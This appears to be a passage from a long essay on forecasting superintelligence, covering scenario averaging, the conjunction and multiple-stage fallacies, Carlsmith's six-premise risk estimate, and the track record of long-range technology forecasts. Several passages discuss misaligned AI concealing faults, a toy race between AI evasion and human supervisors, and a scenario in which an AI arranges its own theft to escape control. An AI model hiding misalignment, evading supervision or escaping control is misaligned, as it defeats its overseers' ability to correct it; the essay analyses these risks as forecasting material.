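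The scenario assumes that America acts wisely, so it doesn't explain how to get the American government to agree. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* considers this reasonable for a positive vision but notes that it leaves out a large obstacle. The authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government convinced superintelligence was coming, and was as dangerous as the project thinks, would probably take over the companies building it, which might well be popular. Plan A relies on many companies in many countries keeping up with one another, so that none has a monopoly. A president who believed this strongly enough to sign the deal might therefore also reject one of its central parts.

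This doesn't show that alignment would take less time than the plan allows, but it does make 2040 a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo doesn't use it as one, and he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

### Averaging the branches

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence follows the automation of AI research after one year, because alignment is easy or nobody waits for it. She gives the other 40% to a ten-year gap, in which people stop until they have solved it. Her mean gap is

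0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 years

Nothing happens at the 4.6-year mark in either branch. A government that prepared for that date would be more than three years late in one branch and more than five years early in the other.

The median does no better, because it jumps from one branch to the other:

| Chance of the one-year gap | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6 years | 1 year |
| 51% | 5.4 years | 1 year |
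| 49% | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 10 years |

Between the middle rows, the forecaster's probability estimate changes by two percentage points, her mean by about two months, and her median by nine years.

Her expected wait can also grow as time passes. At the start, it is 4.6 years. If a year goes by without superintelligence, the one-year gap is no longer possible, and she expects to wait another nine years. She can avoid this confusion by publishing only three numbers, the two gaps and the probability of one of them.

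Real forecasts are smoother than this, but a smooth curve can hide the same problem. Lifland, whose median estimate for takeoff was two years, told Filan there was a 20% chance it would take about ten years or more. From those figures alone, a reader can't tell how much of the long tail comes from difficult research and how much from people choosing to wait.

Outcomes are even harder to average than dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoided the problem in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by describing only what could happen if things go well. He suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Because this forecast is conditional, a takeover by misaligned AI would leave it untested. The essay's optimism about medicine is also no reason to think a good outcome is likely.

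The good branch may not require superintelligence. Amodei described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is roughly what Plan A has during its long pause. Alexander imagines cancer cures by 2035, five years before superintelligence. If he is right, waiting for alignment would delay the last milestone much more than it would delay most of the benefits people hope for.

### Is there a branch point at all?

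Many engineers would say that nobody ever makes a separate decision about alignment. In their view, companies find and fix faults one after another, and the time this takes is part of the ordinary pace of progress. Rodriguez put this view to Kokotajlo, using the Hugging Face attack as her example. She suggested that OpenAI would learn from it and make another attack much less likely, and asked why companies shouldn't carry on like that.

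If she is right, forecasters may not need a separate allowance for alignment. Halstead has noted that unreliable AI already limits how much faster programmers work, so a trend line based on their speed-up should include that limit. He added that the trend might slow if AI's skill improved faster than its trustworthiness, because trustworthiness would hold everything else back.

Kokotajlo answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A system that knows it is misaligned may conceal this for as long as doing so is useful. Fixing faults one at a time works when people can see them, as they usually can in a car or a bridge, but a long list of repairs is little evidence about whether a system is hiding another fault. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both positions. The failure was discovered and OpenAI responded, but it did not establish that its own agents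 were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Gradual engineering progress can still lead to an all-or-nothing outcome. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race between AI systems and the people supervising them. Supervisors need help from AI to keep up, and they get honest help only while they can catch systems that don't cooperate. If they fall behind, they lose that help and fall further behind.

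A toy example shows how sharp the divide can be. Suppose AI's ability to evade supervision doubles with each generation, while the supervisors' ability grows 2.2 times per generation when they are ahead and have honest help, but only 1.5 times when they are behind. Supervisors who start 5% ahead are 69% ahead after five generations, while those who start 5% behind have less than a quarter of the ability they need. Nobody in this example makes a momentous decision, and people might not notice when they pass the turning point.

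*AI 2027* can be read the same way. OpenBrain dismisses or sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027, relies increasingly on Agent-3 for strategy over the summer, and has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity by September. When the committee votes in October, it has already lost many of its options. The least convincing part of the slowdown ending is that a system as capable and well placed as Agent-4 lets people switch it off.

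The vote also matters less if other companies are close behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind at the start of 2027. In that scenario, according to Lifland, a misaligned AI arranges for China to "steal" it, which gives it a way to escape without any committee's approval.

A developer could also create branch points deliberately, so that a series of smaller decisions replaces a single vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a project continually reassess whether it is on course to control systems smarter than people, and define in advance the levels of risk at which work must halt.

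Suppose such a series has four checkpoints, each with an independent 25% chance of causing a six-month halt. The average delay is six months. The chance of no delay is 32%, and the chance of the full two years is less than 1%. The average is a fair summary because most outcomes are close to it. But if one halt has to last until somebody solves a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, the ten-year gap is possible again.

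## How probable is a long chain of phases?

A forecast might predict automated coding, then a stolen model, a whistleblower, a committee vote and finally an economy run by robots. It comes true only if all of these happen, so each added event gives it another way to be wrong. Yet added detail often makes a forecast easier to believe, because the events seem to explain one another.

The chain rule of probability gives the cost of each addition. For a series of steps A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ,

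P(all n steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

The rule is exact even when the steps influence one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. No probability is greater than 1, so adding a step can't raise the product.

| Chance of each step, given the ones before | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
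| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A forecaster who is 90% sure of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence a probability of about 35%. She is right to expect each step when she reaches it, even though all ten probably won't happen.

### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgments follow this arithmetic. They described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.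 Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, though 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on a similar test. Knowing the subject helped less. When practising physicians judged which symptoms a patient would have, they ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

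The test closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% without the invasion and 0.47% with it. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could accompany a break in relations.

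No analyst saw both versions, so none openly contradicted themselves, and both estimates were tiny. But readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see the detailed version and rarely estimate the probability of the plain one.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, which raised people's estimates of both happening. A reader of *AI 2027* can easily make the same mistake by agreeing that America would race harder after China stole OpenBrain's model and forgetting that the theft has to happen first.

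Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students judged it more likely that a businessman under investigation had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. Scenario writers constantly supply motives, because a story works badly when governments and companies act for no reason.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that such errors are partly caused by how the question is asked. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argued that many of them disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. If he is right, forecasters can avoid many of these errors by imagining 100 possible futures, counting those in which China steals the model, and then counting how many of those also contain a faster race. Someone who has just counted 30 futures with a theft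 is unlikely to say that 40 contain a theft followed by a faster race.

### The outcomes nobody lists

Detail also distorts the comparison between a story and its alternatives. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If s(H) is how much support a person can think of for a hypothesis H, and s(A) is the same for its alternative, then

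judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

People usually think of more support for an outcome when they see a list of specific ways it could happen. Suppose a reader finds three units of support for a fast takeoff and three for "something else", and so gives the takeoff 50%. If someone then lists a chip shortage, a treaty and a failed training run, the support for "something else" might rise to six. The reader's probability for the takeoff would then fall to 33%, although "something else" already included every item on the list.

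Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, observed this in 59 hospital doctors who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The others had the same options plus three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave "none of the above" and the new diagnoses a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

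The longer list may well have improved their judgment, since some doctors with the short list had perhaps not thought of appendicitis. The error in a second experiment is harder to excuse. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of just one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Only one of these could happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether he would survive his stay in hospital or die there, the two averages added up to 99%. People can evidently divide 100% between two outcomes, but they give too much to an outcome singled out from several.

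Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for testing how accurate political experts are, found the same problem when he tried scenario exercises, which consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he describes asking experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, and that the average total for Canada was 158% afterward.

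An expert whose probabilities add up to 1.58 can correct them by dividing each by 1.58, which lowers a 40% estimate to about 25%. This correction is imperfect because the exercise didn't inflate every estimate equally. In a review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. More detail also increased it.

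The exercises did the most harm to people who were usually the best forecasters. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain everything with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes were more willing to take an odd future seriously, and those who specialised in the topic inflated their estimates most. *Mind Wide Open* states without qualification that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, but LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited.

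Scenario writing can still produce useful ideas, but Tetlock's results are a reason to write down probabilities before the exercise and to distrust any increase that comes from imagination alone. They are also a reason not to treat agreement among people who have spent months on the same scenario as strong evidence, because those people have imagined one future in far more detail than any other.

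### The multiple-stage fallacy

A critic can dismiss almost any forecast by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Even odds at each of six stages would give about 1.6%.

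Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that Silver's method was bad. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that the method produces low numbers almost regardless of the subject. People who have read about overconfidence hesitate to give anything a probability of 95% or 99%, and multiplying many of their cautious estimates gives a low result. For example, a letter might go through ten stages between the sender and the front door. If each stage works 99.5% of the time, 95% of letters arrive. A cautious critic who never gave a stage more than 80% would expect at most 11% to arrive.

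Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes the same point with the betting on Trump. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. A cautious analyst might have lowered both figures as overconfident and ended up well below the market.

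People also tend to estimate the later steps using only what they know today. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates the following spring. A Trump who was still in the race by then would already have won contests that Silver expected him to lose. Silver should have estimated the later stages as if he had already seen those victories.

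The mistake can be large. Suppose again that a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. Each step in her chain has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard, so her initial probability for any single step is the average, 67.5%. To estimate the probability of the whole chain, she might raise 67.5% to the power of the number of steps, or she might calculate the chain's probability separately for each case and average the two results.

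| Number of steps | Multiplying 67.5% each time | Averaging the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 46% |
| 5 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 2% | 30% |

The right-hand column is correct. Each success makes the easy world more likely, so the chance of success rises to 79% at the second step, 87% at the third and 91% at the fourth. Over ten steps, the careless calculation gives a probability that is too low by a factor of about fifteen.

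A chain of phases also covers only one route to losing control. In *AI 2027*'s racing ending, people lose control after a committee vote, but in the AI Futures Project's later scenario with several competing companies, an AI escapes without such a vote. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the first story gets only the probability of that story, which leaves out the other ways people could lose control.

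Adding up routes can also mislead, as a forum post titled *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes and give each a modest-sounding chance. If the true figure is 2% per route, the total is only 18%. The routes may also fail together. For example, ten ways for an AI to escape will all fail if they all depend on the AI wanting to escape and it doesn't.

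### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind in AI safety is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he argues in six premises that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which is roughly one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. He assigns a probability to each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

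| Premise, in short | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than tempting versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in hugely damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
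| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the probabilities of the premises are enough to double the estimate. If each of the first five probabilities rises by a seventh of its value, so that 40% becomes about 46% and 65% becomes about 74%, the product reaches 10%.

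Adding ten percentage points to every premise's probability (capped at 100%) gives a product of 13%, while subtracting ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. So even someone who accepts the argument can rely on the product for little more than its order of magnitude.

The reviewers who commented on the report disagreed far more than that, with estimates ranging from less than one in a million to more than three in four. Six premises at 10% each multiply to one in a million, and six at 95% each multiply to about 74%. Breaking the argument into steps let the reviewers see which premises they disagreed about, but it did not lead them to agree.

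The conjunction fallacy is not a serious objection to this estimate, because Carlsmith assigns a probability to every premise and lets each one lower the total, which the analysts in Istanbul failed to do. He also avoids the most obvious form of the multiple-stage fallacy by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. It remains uncertain whether anyone can properly imagine those conditions.

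To judge the fifth premise, one has to picture a world in which trustworthy systems have proved much harder to build, companies have used untrustworthy ones anyway, and those have already done enormous damage. That world contains powerful AI and careless people, which makes a complete loss of control more likely than it seems today. But it has also had a disaster that might frighten governments into acting. The earlier steps therefore give reasons both to raise and to lower the odds of the fifth, whereas Yudkowsky's argument suggests that success at each step raises the odds of the next.

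Carlsmith's estimate also covers only the risk from power-seeking AI, which he acknowledges is one of many worries about AI. A power-seeking catastrophe could also happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, if safe systems were only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, the third premise would be false, but a company in a hurry might still build a dangerous one. The product of his probabilities leaves out such cases, so it is too low as an estimate of the whole risk if the individual probabilities are right.

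Other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, which includes AI systems knowing that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The number of steps is partly the writer's choice, so a good estimate should stay about the same when someone splits a step in two or merges two into one. If the estimate drops whenever someone adds a step, the forecaster is probably giving each step too low a probability.

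### Milestones and details

Including broad earlier milestones in a phased forecast of superintelligence barely lowers its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI can do all of a company's coding by 2035. If it can, she gives an 80% chance that AI can also do all the research by then, and if both are true, a 75% chance that superintelligence exists too. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance that all three milestones arrive by 2035. Her probability for superintelligence alone is practically the same, because a superintelligence can by definition also write code and do AI research, at least if running it is cheap enough. The earlier milestones help her estimate that probability.

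The details of a story are different, because superintelligence doesn't imply any of them. If she adds six, such as a theft of the model before coding is automated and a whistleblower who goes to the press, and assigns each a 50% chance given the rest, the 42% falls to about 0.7%. Lifland put the chance of the goals that *AI 2027* chose for its AI systems at roughly 10% or 20%, so that choice alone made the full story at least five times less likely.

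Forecasts of the gaps between milestones fall somewhere in the middle. If a forecaster gives each of two gap estimates a 50% chance of being right to within a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, she has a 25% chance of getting both right. Her chance is higher if the same things make both gaps long or short, as they probably do.

The drawback of such links is that the milestones tend to succeed or fail together, so the forecast depends heavily on whatever links them. In the invented example with ten steps, the 30% came almost entirely from the easy world, since the chance of completing the chain in the hard world was about one in ten thousand. For the road to superintelligence, the link is mostly how far AI can automate AI research, which counting the steps doesn't help to determine.

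The Second Thoughts essay's objection that nearly everything would have to go right for *AI 2027* to come true is therefore weaker against superintelligence arriving at all than against its arriving on schedule. If AI research is easy to automate, several of the things on the essay's list could go right together. But avoiding one unrelated delay, like the honking cars in Waymo's car park, doesn't make avoiding the others more likely. With ten possible delays, each with an independent 10% chance of adding half a year, there is a 65% chance of at least one. A nine-month takeoff would have to avoid all ten to stay on schedule, whereas a forecast that allows a decade could still come true if all ten happened.

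## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Phased forecasts of superintelligence cover two years to several decades, so it would help to know how accurate earlier forecasts over such periods were. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had checked old predictions, to inform the organization's own planning. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that it was difficult to learn much of value from these studies, mainly because old forecasts are so hard to grade.

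Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 RAND study predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A program that did well only on IQ tests might count, and so might one that played chess. The same study expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If that means something like the internet, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

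Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that about 232 million people aged 14 or over would live in the United States in 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who gets half her predictions right is well calibrated if she was 50% confident in each, but overconfident if she was 90% confident. Her record also needs a baseline, because anyone can get a perfect record by making safe predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test would compare her forecasts with a poll of educated people or a straight trend line, but hardly anyone collected such baselines at the time.

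As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the forecasters who produced the best-known long-range studies never went back to check them. They may have had little reason to be careful because they expected that nobody would check. The supplements to *AI 2027* should be easier to grade than forecasts from the 1960s because they define their milestones and attach probabilities to the dates.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

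Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century.

In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", and about 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser's (2017) note on the study. The experts gave some of their best marks to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

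Whether 45% is a good result depends on how hard the forecasts were, which nobody measured in 1967. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that many to come true. In support, he points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that.

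The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how bad such overconfidence is. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to each of the 100 forecasts, of which 45 came true, would have an average score of

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Assigning a 50% probability to every item would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted a fair number of developments, but readers would have been better off ignoring the confidence they attached to their predictions.

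### Right event, wrong year

Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It covered forecasts from 16 documents chosen by Open Philanthropy and published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and concerned technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. The team left out 12 extreme misses and analysed the other 423.

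A forecast counted as a success if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall within it. By these rules, 152 forecasts (36%) succeeded.

But 236 of the events, or 56%, did happen eventually. In 84 of those cases the forecaster was right about the event and wrong about when, which is what anyone making a phased forecast would hope for if they missed a date. This is weaker support for phased forecasting than it looks, because many of the forecasts concerned growing quantities, such as a country's population, and a quantity that keeps growing will eventually reach almost any predicted level.

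Longer forecasts were not less accurate. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34% of the time, and forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 37% of the time. This is partly because the scoring rules allow a margin for error that grows in proportion to the forecast's length.

Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but her team could measure the error only when it had a date on which the event occurred. It had no such date for 187 forecasts, including any whose events are still to come. Those events are the latest of all, so leaving them out understates forecasters' tendency to predict events too early.

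Mullins's baseline was a guesser who picks a random year up to 36 years ahead for an event that falls at random within 59 years. This guesser would succeed 21% of the time. Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing, and random guessing is a very weak baseline. A forecast that extended the trend in world population would have been much harder to beat.

Mullins reports that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but her results do not show this. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases (17%), compared with 21% for guessing. Her test could have shown that a method was worse than guessing, but the sample was too small to show this for expert opinion. That inconclusive result is not evidence that the experts did better than guessing.

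Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, against 38% for formal models and 31% for scenarios and games. But the trend forecasts came from just three documents, and their success rates ranged widely, from 20% for one by the UN's food agency to 68% for one by NASA. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the forecasters. The results therefore give only weak support for trusting the trend lines behind the early chapters of *AI 2027* more than the storytelling in the later ones.

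### Military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much more encouraging results for weapons forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of which was a novel. Ten senior scientists at the US Army graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, and the average grade was 0.76 on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

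Kott and Perconti contrast this with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, an earlier project from Mullins's company, in which only 14% of technology forecasts longer than ten years succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if a tested system existed in any developed country in 2020 or earlier, even if it had never entered regular use, so a weapon that arrived in 2003 would count. Under Fye's rules, as under Mullins's, a forecast for 2020 could fail because the event came too soon.

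The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One writer predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted that an aerial gunship would carry one. With both on the list, at least one was almost certain to earn a point. The grading also left out important technologies that none of the five works predicted, a gap Kott and Perconti themselves call profound.

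They also give a figure of 89% under an even looser standard, which counts any forecast that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was continuing. Forecasts of fusion power would have met that standard for decades, although no fusion plant yet supplies commercial power.

| | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, graded by Albright | 100 | 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
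| Mullins | 423 | 10 to 36 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, or within a stated range | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20 to 30 | System available by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

The studies' grading rules differ too much to rank their results. Differences within a study are more informative, because the same graders applied the same rules to every forecast. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright had found a similar split in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field.

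Because AI is an information technology, the record on computing gives some support to AI forecasts, but it supports forecasts of the first milestone better than forecasts of what follows. Albright's explanation for that record was that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to expect more of the same. A forecaster of takeoff expects the trend itself to change once AI does the research. The record also suggests more caution about the robots and factories at the end of the racing story than about the software at the beginning.

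### Slow changes in world politics

The studies so far grade forecasts taken from old books. Philip Tetlock instead collected forecasts in advance, as a sideline to the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probabilities of events up to 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the full 25 years had passed.

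They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. One set of questions asked whether each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The other, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions (all about India, Pakistan or North Korea) and 23% of the border questions.

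| Average Brier score, all horizons | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

All these scores look excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always saying 50%, mostly because the events were rare. A harder test is to compare them with the score from giving every country the same probability, set in hindsight to how often such events happened. The nuclear specialists beat that score, and they didn't simply give high probabilities to every country. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

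On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast with distance. Even so, the forecasts retained some value after a quarter of a century. The 25-year border forecasts scored about 0.15, while the rule with hindsight would have scored

0.225 × (1 − 0.225) ≈ 0.17

This seems to me the best evidence that some people can know something useful about events 25 years away, though Tetlock and colleagues are careful not to overstate it. They describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only 4 forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and all of them spent only about a minute on each country.

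The forecasters also underestimated how much risk builds up over time, a mistake that matters for any long forecast. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 10% risk over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over twenty-five. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the calculated increase.

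### Are futurists any good?

People who ask whether forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention are often thinking of a different kind of forecaster, the public visionary who makes predictions on many subjects. Two writers have checked these visionaries' predictions and reached opposite conclusions.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky looked for people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. The firm Arb Research searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, and graded predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

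| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

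Dan Luu checked the predictions of futurists from Wikipedia's list and found that all those he could score had poor records. He rated Ray Kurzweil, best known for predicting a technological singularity, 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or mostly about dates still to come.

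Part of the disagreement comes from how the forecasters were selected. Luu's list consists of people known as futurists, and bold claims may help someone become known as one. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein became famous for their stories, which Arb left out of its assessment. We can't learn much from either sample about people who forecast one technology for a living. Luu found better predictors among people with deep knowledge of a particular field, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, but he chose these examples from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

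The graders also differed widely in strictness, as assessments of Kurzweil's predictions show. An article by Peter Diamandis credits him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that the article cited and got 7%. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. In the first, on predictions for 2009, roughly as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In the second, on predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The assessments did not all cover the same predictions, but that can't plausibly explain the gap between 7% and 86%.

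Small scoring choices can matter too. Luu says Kaku's 3% would become 6% if one prediction got full credit instead of half, which implies that Luu scored about 17 predictions and Kaku earned half a point in total. Arb's figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting all of those as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, still far above anyone on Luu's list.

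The hardest thing to establish is how difficult each prediction was. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's assessment, mainly by betting on very conservative outcomes against people who had made rash predictions, so his score doesn't show that he forecasts twice as well as Asimov. Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Heinlein's score fell to 6%, as one would expect, but Asimov's rose to 48% and Clarke's to 58%, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. It is hard to judge in hindsight how surprising a correct prediction was when it was made.

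Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, setting aside how confident they were. Luu asks whose methods deserve trust. Someone could accept both sets of grades and conclude that good guessers get nearly half of their bold predictions right, while people who promote their predictions as certain get very few right.

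I think Karnofsky is right on the narrow point, since the Big Three clearly weren't guessing blindly. I am less convinced by his further claim that today's AI forecasts should be more reliable because forecasters have put in far more work, weighed the evidence and trained themselves to use probabilities. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of a think tank's work, and about 45% of their forecasts came true, compared with 44% for Asimov, who made his in magazine pieces and essays he wrote on the side. The forecasts may have differed in difficulty, but these results don't show that effort helped. Training in probabilities may help more, because overconfidence spoiled Kahn and Wiener's record.

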